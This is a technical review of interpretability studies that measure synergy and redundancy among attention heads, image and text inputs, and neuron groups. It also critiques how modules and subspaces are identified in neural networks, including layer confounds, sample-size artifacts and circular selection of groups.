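These comparisons don't separate the effect of a head's score from the effect of its layer. Suppose a model has 30 layers of ten heads, and the 75 highest-scoring heads are all in the middle ten layers. A random set of 75 heads would have only about 25 in those layers. If middle layers matter more on mathematics problems for any reason, damaging the high-scoring set will do more harm than damaging the random one, even if the score doesn't predict which heads matter within a layer. The study compares sets with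 equal numbers of parameters, but describes no random sets that take the same number of heads from each layer as the high-scoring set.

The direction of this bias isn't obvious in advance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite pruning studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, and explain the results by saying that the tasks required little integration. This may be true, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because any task on which middle layers don't matter can be classified as one that needs no integration.

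In their last experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, but updated only half of its attention heads. They chose the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, and ran each version five times. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage, measured as Hedges' g (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs), was about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

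A g of 5.0 means the gap is large compared with the variation between runs, but it may still be small in percentage points. The comparison with the random half is much less certain. With five runs in each group, the 95% interval for a g of 1.4 is roughly 0 to 2.8. A random half also contains about half of the synergistic heads, which should shrink the gap. The difference in layers affects this experiment too, since updating the synergistic half mostly means updating the middle of the model.

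Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain why supervised training showed no difference by citing research that such training encourages memorization, which could take place in any head. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the training method may not be the reason. Riedl and Rosas call the core "causally necessary" for abilities that require integration. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that damaging or training the high-scoring heads affects performance in mathematics more than doing the same to the other sets of heads.

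### The same atoms in a study of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues applied the two atoms to heads while models answered ten questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in up to 2,048 tokens each. They call persistent synergy a "composition score" and persistent redundancy a "preservation score", and subtract the scores directly instead of subtracting their ranks.

In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the highest composition scores relative to preservation were again in the middle layers. This region began earlier in the 4-billion-parameter version and was broader in the 14-billion-parameter version. These results extend the finding to longer reasoning, but they don't independently validate the measure, because the study uses the same atoms and output lengths, and also uses MMI.

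When Zhang and colleagues instead treated each layer's feed-forward block as a unit, the composition score rose gradually with depth rather than peaking in the middle. When each unit was a whole layer, with its attention and feed-forward outputs added together, the score did peak, but somewhat after the middle. The location of the "core" therefore depends on the choice of units, even when the model and the questions stay the same.

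For the ablation test, they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B in order of score. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they started with the composition-oriented heads, more slowly in random order, and slowest when they started with the preservation-oriented heads. They left out the first and last layers, which removes the most obvious differences between layers, but they describe no matching across the remaining layers.

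Their other experiments show why that matching is important. When they skipped whole layers, skipping a middle layer usually changed the later layers' contributions the most. They also gave the model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern with different words. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the pattern from what one layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences made from the other set of words. It did best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify.

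This is good evidence that middle layers represent abstract patterns, and it doesn't depend on a redundancy measure. But it also suggests that middle-layer heads may matter regardless of their scores, so a ranking that merely favored the middle layers could produce the same ablation results.

### Pairs and triples in a game-theoretic study

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) goes beyond pairs of heads and seems to find the opposite of synergy. It treats heads as players in a coalition game and measures what each coalition adds to its smaller parts. On 500 examples from GSM8K, it records which token each head attends to most strongly. A coalition's value depends on H, the joint entropy of its heads' records.

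For two heads, the added value is

H₁ + H₂ − H₁₂,

which is their mutual information. It can't be negative, so the positive values for all pairs are true by construction. They show at most that heads behave similarly, and would be classed as redundancy in most other studies.

For three heads, the added value is

H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃ − H₁ − H₂ − H₃ − H₁₂₃.

The paper's formulas are inconsistent about signs, but this version fits how Bouchaffra interprets the results. It gives −1 when three heads are copies of one bit, and +1 when two hold independent bits and the third holds their exclusive-or. Every value Bouchaffra computed for a triple was negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy among groups of three. The triples come only from the first layer in GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, but from every layer in the newer TinyLlama.

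However, the sample size may explain these values. In BERT, nearly all pairs have a mutual information of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. We would get this number if each head's record were different for every one of the 500 examples, even if the heads attended to completely different things. We saw the same problem with exact activations.

The only triple the paper reports in detail also fits this explanation. Suppose two of the heads each identify every example and the third has an entropy of 5.403. Every coalition with at least one of the first two then has an entropy of 6.215, and the formula gives −5.403. The paper reports about −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2, and notes that head 1 has unusually low entropy. Using more examples, or a coarser record of what each head attends to, would show whether the redundancy is real.

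The negative triples don't contradict the synergistic core. They involve no target, neither the model's output nor the heads' later states. The triples from GPT-2 and BERT also come only from the first layer, and the study of the synergistic core classifies early layers as redundant too.

Bouchaffra also prunes heads with a score that adds a head's entropy to half of its total mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer of GPT-2 raised its perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, while random pruning raised it to about 38. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. Taking the same share from every layer avoids the bias toward middle layers. But the score rises when a head shares more information with others, so it favors keeping redundant heads, which the core study found safest to damage. The pruning may work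 simply because it removes heads whose attention hardly varies.

### An image and a text as the two sources

Units can also be inputs to the network rather than parts of it. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses the image and the text as the two sources and the model's answer to a multiple-choice question as the target. Synergy here is information about the answer that the image and the text provide together but neither provides alone.

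The study tested 26 models on four sets of questions. To see what a model would answer from the text alone, it replaced the image's numerical representation with random noise of a similar size, and it replaced the text's representation in the same way to test the image alone. It used Bertschinger and colleagues' redundancy measure, which avoids MMI's artificial synergy, and estimated it with neural networks.

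Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. Most of the variation was in synergy and in information unique to the text. Synergy was high on MMBench (general questions about images) and POPE (whether a named object is present), and models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Synergy was lower on Reefknot (a test for invented details) and PMC-VQA (medical questions), and its rank correlations with accuracy were only 0.36 and 0.43.

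The question format explains part of this. Suppose an image shows either a cat or a dog, and the text offers "A: cat, B: dog" or the reverse. The correct letter depends on both the animal and the order of the options, as in an exclusive-or. The whole bit is therefore synergistic when the target is the letter, but unique to the image when the target is the animal's name. A model can show high synergy just by recognizing an animal and finding its letter.

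POPE has a similar structure, because the answer is "yes" only if the object in the question matches one in the image. A model must have synergy to answer such questions correctly, so the correlation between synergy and accuracy is partly a result of the question format. The format does not explain the differences between datasets, though, since a model can also ignore the image and choose the most plausible option. Models did this more on Reefknot and PMC-VQA.

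As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how far accuracy dropped. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy on MMBench and POPE, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. This supports the interpretation that these models use the image, but it isn't a fully separate test, because the synergy estimate already uses the answers a model gives when noise replaces the image.

When a provisional answer was read from each layer, synergy between image and text typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers, dipped near the output and then rose sharply in the final layer. The core study, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, instead found late layers to be redundant. The findings are compatible because the first describes how the answer depends on the inputs, while the second describes how the lengths of attention heads' outputs persist.

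Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5, which combines an image encoder with a language model. Synergy stayed low while they trained only the connection between the two, and rose once they trained the language model to follow instructions about images. In the smaller version, synergy increased more, while in the larger one, the information unique to the text increased more.

### "Synergy heads" that may have no synergy

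Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, bring the two kinds of unit together by asking how much each attention head relies on the image and how much on the text. They run each head four times, with the image, the text, both or neither replaced by noise, and compare the directions of its output vectors. The similarity of two vectors is

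Sim(a, b) = ½ (1 + cos(a, b)),

which is 1 if they point the same way and ½ if they are perpendicular. A head's visual score is how much more its normal output resembles the one with only the text replaced than the one with both replaced. The language score is the same with the image replaced.

Qin and colleagues classify heads with a large visual share as visual heads and heads with a large language share as language heads. They call the rest "synergy heads", apart from heads with too little effect to matter. They also calculate a synergy score by subtracting the visual and language scores from the total, but they write that it "is not the true synergy measure", and the classification relies mainly on the other two scores.

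A head can count as a synergy head even if it only adds visual and language information. Suppose a head adds a visual vector to a language vector of equal length, and that these two vectors and their noise replacements are all perpendicular. Replacing one vector leaves a similarity of 0.75, and replacing both leaves 0.5. The visual and language scores are therefore 0.25 each. They add up to the total score of 0.5, so the synergy score is 0. The head still counts as a synergy head if an even split between image and text is typical of the model, because its own split is even.

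The cutoffs also depend on the median head. If most heads in a model got 90% of their score from the text, those heads would be typical and would therefore count as synergy heads.

In the heads that Qin and colleagues call synergy heads, the balance between image and text was different when models described things that were not in the image than when they were correct. The number and strength of purely visual or purely language heads changed much less. Qin and colleagues then adjusted the balance while the model was writing by scaling the image and text contributions to each synergy head. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut a standard score for invented objects in captions from 51.0 to 36.9 and raised accuracy on POPE from 84.0% to 88.5%. Reducing the image's share in correct answers could cause new errors. These interventions are evidence that the balance matters, but they don't test whether the heads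 carry synergistic information.

### How the meaning of "synergy" changes

Riedl and Rosas call "synergy" an umbrella term in AI research, and these studies show how much it can cover.

| Study | Units | Target | What counts as synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Pairs of heads or experts | The pair's output lengths at the next token | Joint information that persists, including that of independent heads under MMI |
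| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of heads, feed-forward blocks or layers | The pair's output lengths at the next token | The same atom, under the name "composition" |
| Bouchaffra | Groups of heads in one layer | None | A positive added value when heads form a group |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | The model's answer | Information about the answer that requires both inputs |
| Qin and colleagues | Image and text within one head | None, since the scores compare the head's own outputs | A typical mix of image and text |

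Suppose one head in a model answers the cat-or-dog question by comparing the animal in the image with the order of the options. With the answer letter as the target, Xiu and colleagues would find a full bit of synergy. If the head's output always has the same length and only its direction gives the answer, the method of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues would find no synergy in any pair of heads that includes it. Qin and colleagues might call it a synergy head or a visual head, depending on how the model's other heads divide their reliance between image and text. Bouchaffra's method would measure this head only as part of a group, based on where the heads attend rather than on the answer.

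## How can neurons be grouped into modules?

The designers of a language model define its attention heads and any experts. A plain layer of neurons has no such divisions, so researchers who want larger units must find groups in a trained network or train the network to form them. They usually call a group a module if its neurons work closely together and largely separately from the rest. A few modules can replace hundreds of neurons as the sources of a decomposition, subject to the coarse-graining bound. But the rule for choosing the modules can largely determine whether they look redundant or synergistic.

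### Scoring pairs and clustering the scores

Most methods first give each pair of neurons a similarity score, such as the correlation between their activities. They then look for groups whose members have high scores with each other and low scores with other neurons.

For the clustering step, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, use a score from network science called modularity:

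Q = Σ (w_g − s_g²),

where the sum runs over the groups. The share of all similarity that lies between members of group g is w_g. The share that belongs to the group's neurons is s_g, with each pair's score split equally between its two neurons. Squaring s_g gives the share one would expect inside the group if similarity were spread at random.

Suppose that among four neurons, the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 each score 0.8 and the other four pairs each score 0.1, for a total of 2. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives w_g = 0.4 and s_g = 0.5 for both groups, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives Q = −0.4, and putting all four neurons in one group gives Q = 0. With two groups, Q can't exceed 0.5.

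Finding the best grouping is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly for large layers. Lange and colleagues start with a fast approximate split and then repeatedly reassign one neuron at a time. The method determines the number of groups, and it rarely produced more than six for a layer of 64 neurons. It assigns whole neurons to groups, so it can miss a module made of directions that many neurons share.

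### What drives a neuron and what the neuron affects

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs drive them or because they affect the same outputs. Suppose neurons X₁ and X₂ both copy a random bit a, while X₃ and X₄ both copy an independent bit b. The network's first output adds X₁ and X₃, and its second adds X₂ and X₄. Grouping neurons by the inputs that drive them puts X₁ with X₂, but grouping them by the outputs they affect puts X₁ with X₃.

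Lange and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained networks. They used two "upstream" scores, based on what drives the neurons:

- how strongly two neurons' activities vary together across images
- how similarly the neurons respond to small changes in the pixels

They also used two "downstream" scores, based on what the neurons affect:

- how similarly small changes in the two neurons alter the network's outputs
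- how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the other

Each score came in a raw version and a version that corrects for neurons with unusually large values, which made eight scores in total.

They trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to classify MNIST digits, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They computed the similarity scores on held-out test images. For comparison, they analyzed 500 untrained networks.

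The upstream scores mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, as did the downstream scores. But the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones, even for the same layer of the same network. This difference was already present in untrained networks, and training slightly reduced it. The networks were small, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task, classifying digits, may not require modules at all. Still, the result means that a study should say which kind of similarity defines its modules.

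A high Q can reflect redundancy within groups rather than a division of the task into parts. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than either of the two weight penalties they tested, though they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a group near-copies of each other, so that one can stand in for another. High Q in a network trained with dropout is therefore largely a sign of this redundancy. In the four-neuron example, raising the scores of the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 from 0.4 to 0.8 raises Q from 0.17 to 0.3 without changing the groups.

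### Minimizing the information between groups

Instead of scoring pairs of neurons, one can measure how much whole groups share. Shaker, Yu and Alesiani (2021), in *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning*, propose choosing the groups G₁, …, G_K that minimize

J = Σ I(Gᵢ;Gⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups. The number of groups must be set in advance, because a single group containing every neuron always gives J = 0.

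The table shows this for two sets of four binary neurons. In the first set, X₁ and X₂ copy one bit and X₃ and X₄ copy another, as before. In the second, X₁ and X₂ are independent bits, X₃ is their exclusive-or, and X₄ is an unrelated bit. The values give the information shared between the two groups, in bits.

| Grouping | Two pairs of copies | Exclusive-or and an unrelated bit |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0 | 1 |
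| {1,3} and {2,4} | 2 | 1 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 2 | 1 |
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} and {1,3,4} | 1 | 1 |
| {3} and {1,2,4} | 1 | 1 |
| {4} and {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 |

Minimizing J groups the copies together in the first case and the three neurons that form the exclusive-or in the second. Clustering by pairwise correlation would miss the second group because no two of its neurons are correlated. Lange and colleagues mention this limitation of their method. They tried comparing whole groups, but existing measures of similarity between groups depend heavily on group size, and they found no obvious way to correct for this.

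The second case also shows that minimizing J can separate a single neuron from all the others. A neuron that never fires shares no information with the others, so isolating it gives J = 0 in any layer. Requiring groups of similar size prevents this, but then all three equal splits in the exclusive-or case tie at 1 bit.

Checking every grouping soon becomes infeasible as the number of neurons grows. Four neurons can be split into two groups in seven ways, but 64 neurons can be split in about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ ways. At a billion splits per second, checking them all would take about 290 years. Each check would also require estimating the mutual information between two groups with many neurons, which is difficult with limited data. Clustering the same 64 neurons by similarity needs only 2,016 pairwise scores.

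Shaker and colleagues wanted to use groups to help a network learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, but in their main experiments they grouped neurons by their connections rather than by J. Random groups worked about as well, with average accuracy after the last task within 0.6 percentage points on all four image collections. In a smaller experiment on one collection, the measured independence of the groups seemed to increase as training continued, even for random groups. They consider this too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that a network can adapt to initially arbitrary groups.

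### Training a network to keep two groups independent

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, avoid the search by fixing the groups before training. They divided the 40 neurons of a recurrent network into two halves and trained it to minimize

task error + weight penalty + λ × estimated information between the halves,

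where λ sets how much the last term matters. A second network estimates the information by learning to tell apart two kinds of data: the states of both halves at the same moment, and states paired at random. If the halves are independent, the two kinds look the same and the estimate is zero.

The networks had to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by input pulses. Across 20 runs, the correlations between neurons had an average modularity of 0.299, compared with −0.016 for networks trained without the information term. Every network solved the task, so keeping the halves independent did not prevent learning.

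The modularity result mainly shows that the training method worked, because low correlation between the halves is close to what the networks were trained to achieve. The halves also specialized, which is more informative because the training goal didn't specify which bit each half should remember. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in how strongly each half correlated with the two outputs averaged 0.62, compared with 0.07 without the information term.

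But a network can also make the halves independent by barely using one of them. In 10 of the 20 runs, the connections between neurons did not form two clear groups. In the example Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise. Two groups share no information if one has none, so a low J doesn't show that both groups are useful.

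Tomoda and colleagues also trained networks to separate the sum of two chaotic signals. This time they used an algorithm to find groups in the correlations without giving it the original halves. Its groups closely matched the halves, scoring 0.926 out of 1, compared with 0.018 for networks trained without the information term. Removing the weight penalty hardly changed the modularity of the activity but reduced that of the connections from 0.088 to 0.013. Neurons can therefore form separate groups in their activity while remaining closely connected.

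### Giving each neuron a goal based on PID

The trained networks mentioned earlier, in which PID atoms define each neuron's goal, group each neuron's inputs rather than the neurons. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz et al., 2025) divides these inputs into the signal the neuron processes and a context signal, such as the correct label. These two classes are the sources, and the neuron's output is the target. To learn a classification task, the neuron adjusts its weights to increase the redundant information, so that its output reflects what the signal and the label have in common.

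If every neuron does this independently, many of them end up encoding the same thing. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, therefore add a third source, the other neurons in the layer. Each neuron maximizes

G = Σ γ_α Π_α + γ_res H_res.

Π_α is the size of one of the 18 atoms of a three-source PID, and H_res is the part of the output's entropy that the inputs don't explain. The weights γ determine which of these quantities the neuron should increase or decrease.

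Schneider and colleagues first rewarded only one atom, the information that the image and the label each provide but the other neurons do not. A network with 100 hidden neurons classified 92.8% of MNIST test images correctly. Tuning all 19 weights raised this to 94.9%, about the same as a network of the same size trained by backpropagation, the standard method that sends error signals back through the whole network. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the best version reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation.

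They then set individual weights to zero and found that only four were critical on MNIST. One strongly rewarded the atom used in the first version, and another penalized information that the image shared with other neurons but not with the label. On CIFAR10, the most important weights rewarded information shared by the image and the label, including information that other neurons already carried. Some overlap between neurons may therefore help with harder images, although accuracy was only about 42% with both this method and backpropagation.

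The decomposition stays small because each class of inputs counts as one source, however many inputs it contains. Schneider and colleagues combine each class into a single weighted sum and sort the result into 20 levels. Before this sorting, the sums together keep all the information the inputs carry about the neuron's output, because the inputs affect the output only through these sums. But using the full inputs as sources could still give different atoms. For example, the image largely determines the label, so the full image can provide information that its weighted sum does not.

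### Testing whether the whole is more than its parts

Once we have chosen the modules, we can ask whether they hold information together that none of them holds alone. Riedl and Rosas describe a test for a proposed whole-system variable V, which is calculated from the current state of all the parts. The test compares what V reveals about its own future with what the parts reveal about it separately:

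Ψ = I(V_t;V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ I(X_{k,t};V_{t+ℓ}),

where X_k is part k and ℓ is the time lag.

Suppose two neurons take new random values at each step, but their exclusive-or, V, stays the same. V predicts its own next value perfectly, while neither neuron alone predicts it at all, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If instead V is a lasting bit that three neurons copy, each neuron predicts V's next value, so the formula subtracts the same bit three times and Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2.

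This repeated subtraction can also hide synergy, so a negative Ψ doesn't rule it out. Suppose V consists of two lasting bits. Each of three neurons holds a copy of the first bit, and the second can be read only from all three together. V predicts 2 bits of its own future and each neuron predicts 1, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though the second bit is entirely synergistic.

A positive Ψ implies synergy if no atom is negative. V is calculated from the parts, so it can't predict its future better than all the parts together do. If V predicts more than the sum of what the parts predict separately, their average degree of redundancy, r, must be below 1. With limited data, chance patterns can distort Ψ, so researchers often correct it by comparing it with values from shuffled data.

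The choice of V matters too. Riedl and Rosas note that V can be learned by maximizing Ψ. A high Ψ on the data used to find V would then be unsurprising, so Ψ should be checked on new data.

### How the choice of groups affects the result

Choosing groups that share little information limits what a later decomposition can find. For two groups and a target Y, the PID equations and the rules of mutual information give

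S − R = I(G₁;G₂|Y) − I(G₁;G₂).

The first term on the right is the information the groups share given Y. Neither term can be negative, so if the groups were chosen to make I(G₁;G₂) = 0, synergy must be at least as large as redundancy, whatever the target and the redundancy measure. Reporting that such modules are "more synergistic than redundant" then mostly restates how they were chosen. Redundancy can still be positive. For example, if Y is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, MMI gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

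The four copying neurons show how strong this effect can be. As before, X₁ and X₂ copy a, and X₃ and X₄ copy b. Both bits now change at random, but their exclusive-or, V, stays the same. The table shows how many bits of information two groupings give about the next value of V, assuming non-negative atoms.

| Grouping | Shared between groups | Redundancy | Synergy | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
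| {1,3} and {2,4} | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both rows have the same network, target and joint information. The grouping that minimizes shared information makes V look like a property of the whole, while the other grouping makes V look redundant.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (Papadopouli and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of neurons in spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. For each neuron, the study groups the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincide with that neuron's much more often than chance would predict. It finds that the neuron is more likely to fire when more of its group fires. Some such relationship is expected, because the group was chosen for its correlation with that neuron.

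Other results in the study are less circular. A neuron's probability of firing stays low until enough of the group is active and then rises, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Papadopouli and colleagues define the groups using the original test images and keep them unchanged when adding noise or adversarial changes to the images. These changes disrupt the relationship between group activity and firing. Shuffling the network's weights breaks up the pattern of correlations, so the pattern depends on what the network learned. The researchers leave causal tests for future work.

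A layer can be split in so many ways that the lowest estimate of shared information may be low partly by chance. Choosing the groups on one set of inputs and measuring their shared information on another removes this bias. The constraint in the equation above still applies, because groups that really share little information will also share little on new inputs.

A decomposition can be more informative when its target played no part in choosing the groups. The equation still prevents redundancy from exceeding synergy when the groups are independent, but it doesn't determine how much information each group has about the target or whether that information is unique. For the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, information about a is unique to the first group, while information about the exclusive-or is synergistic. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show whether the chosen groups are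 unusual.

Ablation can test whether the groups have separate effects. If both halves of a memory network in Tomoda and colleagues' study have specialized, silencing either half should destroy only one of the two remembered bits. In the run where one half performed almost all of the memory task, silencing the other should make little difference.

Groups of neurons that share no information may still affect the same outputs. In the earlier network of four copying neurons, the first output adds X₁ and X₃, and the second adds X₂ and X₄. Silencing X₁ and X₂ disrupts both outputs, even though this pair shares no information with the other two neurons. Silencing X₁ and X₃ disrupts only the first output, even though the other two neurons carry the same 2 bits as the silenced pair.

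## Can separate functions lie in subspaces rather than in neurons?

Grouping whole neurons can miss functions that a layer separates along different directions in its activation space. To find these directions, researchers change the layer's coordinates and ablate the new coordinates instead of the neurons. The results depend on which coordinate changes they allow.

### Two functions that share two neurons

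Suppose a network has to report two independent signals, a and b, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. One of its layers has two neurons:

h₁ = (a − b)/√2
h₂ = (a + b)/√2.

For function A, the network outputs the sign of h₁ + h₂, which equals √2 a. For function B, it outputs the sign of h₂ − h₁, which equals √2 b. Both outputs are always correct, and each depends equally on both neurons.

If we silence the first neuron, the network must compute both functions from h₂ alone. When a and b are equal, the sign of h₂ gives the right answer for both. When they differ, h₂ is 0 and the network's answers are no better than chance. Accuracy on each function therefore falls to 75%. Silencing the second neuron has the same effect.

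Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = a
z₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = b.

To silence z₁, we set it to 0 and convert back to neuron activities, which gives h₁ = −b/√2 and h₂ = b/√2. Function B still reads √2 b, but function A reads 0.

| Silenced | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| First neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Second neuron | 75% | 75% |
| z₁ | 50% | 100% |
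| z₂ | 100% | 50% |

The rotation also changes the information decomposition. Before it, each neuron carries half a bit about a and the pair carries 1 bit, which MMI divides into half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. After it, the joint information is still 1 bit, because invertible recodings preserve it, but all of it is unique to z₁.

### A hierarchy of coordinate changes

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such separations in trained networks. They write the new coordinates as

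z = Qh,

where h is the vector of a layer's activations and Q is a square matrix. They then split z into a block z_A for function A, a block z_B for function B, and a remainder for everything else the layer represents. They compare three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes and keeps all lengths and angles the same.
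- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so the new axes need not be perpendicular.

If a and b in the example lay along directions 60 degrees apart, no pair of perpendicular axes would match both, but an invertible matrix could use those two directions as its axes. Bounding the matrix's condition number keeps it from magnifying tiny differences without limit. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction, and it equals 1 for a rotation.

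Saha and colleagues train Q in one of two ways. For recurrent networks, whose tasks have known correct outputs, they train it together with two linear readers. One must produce task A's answer from z_A alone, and the other task B's answer from z_B alone. This makes each block sufficient for its task but doesn't ensure the network needs the block, since the remainder may also hold the same information.

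Pretrained image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so the researchers use inputs that share one property and differ in another. Two pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles share content, while two scenes in the same style share style. For each picture, training lowers

L_A = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ].

Here s⁺ is the picture's similarity in block A to a partner with the same content. The s⁻ values are its similarities to other pictures, and τ is a constant. Lowering L_A draws pictures with the same content together in block A and pushes others apart. Block B uses the same formula, but with partners that share the picture's style.

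The test for the recurrent networks is a double dissociation, a result in which ablating one block harms only A and ablating the other harms only B. Let T_A be the drop in accuracy on A after ablating z_A, and let C_A be the drop on B after the same ablation. T_B and C_B are the corresponding drops after ablating z_B. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = max{ min(T_A, T_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0 }.

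The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects. In the two-neuron example, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the neurons and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the rotated axes. When guessing is right half the time, the index cannot exceed 0.5 unless ablation makes the network worse than guessing. Values are therefore not directly comparable between tasks where guessing succeeds at different rates.

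### Recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once and found clusters of specialized neurons in some networks, but not in those that used tanh. Saha and colleagues repeated this with 256 neurons and 11 tasks. They mainly compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much on one of these tasks as on the other, compared with only 30% in tanh networks.

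In the softplus networks, assigning neurons to tasks by this difference in variance gave a DDI of 0.59. Rotations raised it to 0.73, and invertible maps gave 0.70. In the tanh networks, the same assignment gave 0.00, and a search for the best permutation gave only 0.08, while rotations reached 0.37 and invertible maps 0.47. The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate, but along directions that combine neurons. Tanh acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, so this result also shows that such a basis can have little effect on whether tasks align with individual neurons.

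Some of this rise comes from the procedure. Permutations are a special case of orthogonal matrices, which are a special case of invertible ones, so the best possible score can't fall as the set of allowed matrices grows. The search over rotations starts from the assignment of neurons, and the search over invertible maps starts from the learned rotation. Each search keeps the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy. The 0.47 is also the highest value among the block sizes and condition limits that the researchers tried.

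But allowing any invertible map didn't separate tasks that share a computation. When the second task was the same comparison with a delay, or with a cue about which stimuli to attend to, the best index was about 0.05. The final scores also come from trials that weren't used to train Q.

A second experiment needed the full freedom of an invertible map. Ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and color and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Permutations and rotations gave an index near 0. Invertible maps gave these average accuracies:

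| Ablated | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Color block | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is about three quarters of the highest index possible here, which is about 0.37, and ablating the motion block reduces motion accuracy almost to guessing. The remainder matters to both tasks, so the two functions are only partly separable.

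To test whether a flexible map could produce this result from any data, Saha and colleagues compared the learned maps with two controls. Random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts as the learned maps, but in different directions, had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers had an index of 0.010, while the learned maps had 0.261. The maps trained on shuffled answers are the more useful control because they were also optimized.

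In the same networks, a direction could predict a variable well without being necessary for the task. Regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted the strength of the color signal (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the networks can evidently get the same information from other directions.

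### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For pretrained models, Saha and colleagues ablated nothing. They tested the blocks by retrieval, using 100 scenes that each appeared in the same 100 artistic styles. For each picture, they found its 99 nearest neighbours within a block and counted how many shared its style or its content. Style selectivity is the share of style matches in the style block divided by the share in the content block, and content selectivity is the reverse. A value of 1 means that the blocks don't differ. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

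| Matrix | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models followed the same pattern. ResNets were the main exception, with weak style retrieval in every block.

For language models, one block had to retrieve sentences with the same grammatical template, and the other had to retrieve paraphrases. The score is the intended block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the intended block's accuracy. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, permutations scored 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning on the single nearest neighbour. Rotations scored 0.85 and 0.67, and invertible maps scored 0.94 and 0.66. The extra freedom of invertible maps over rotations helped with syntax but not with meaning.

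Retrieval shows how a block arranges inputs, not whether the model relies on that arrangement. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but not texture judgments. Shuffling the labels gave selectivities close to 1, so the arrangement does reflect something in the model's activations.

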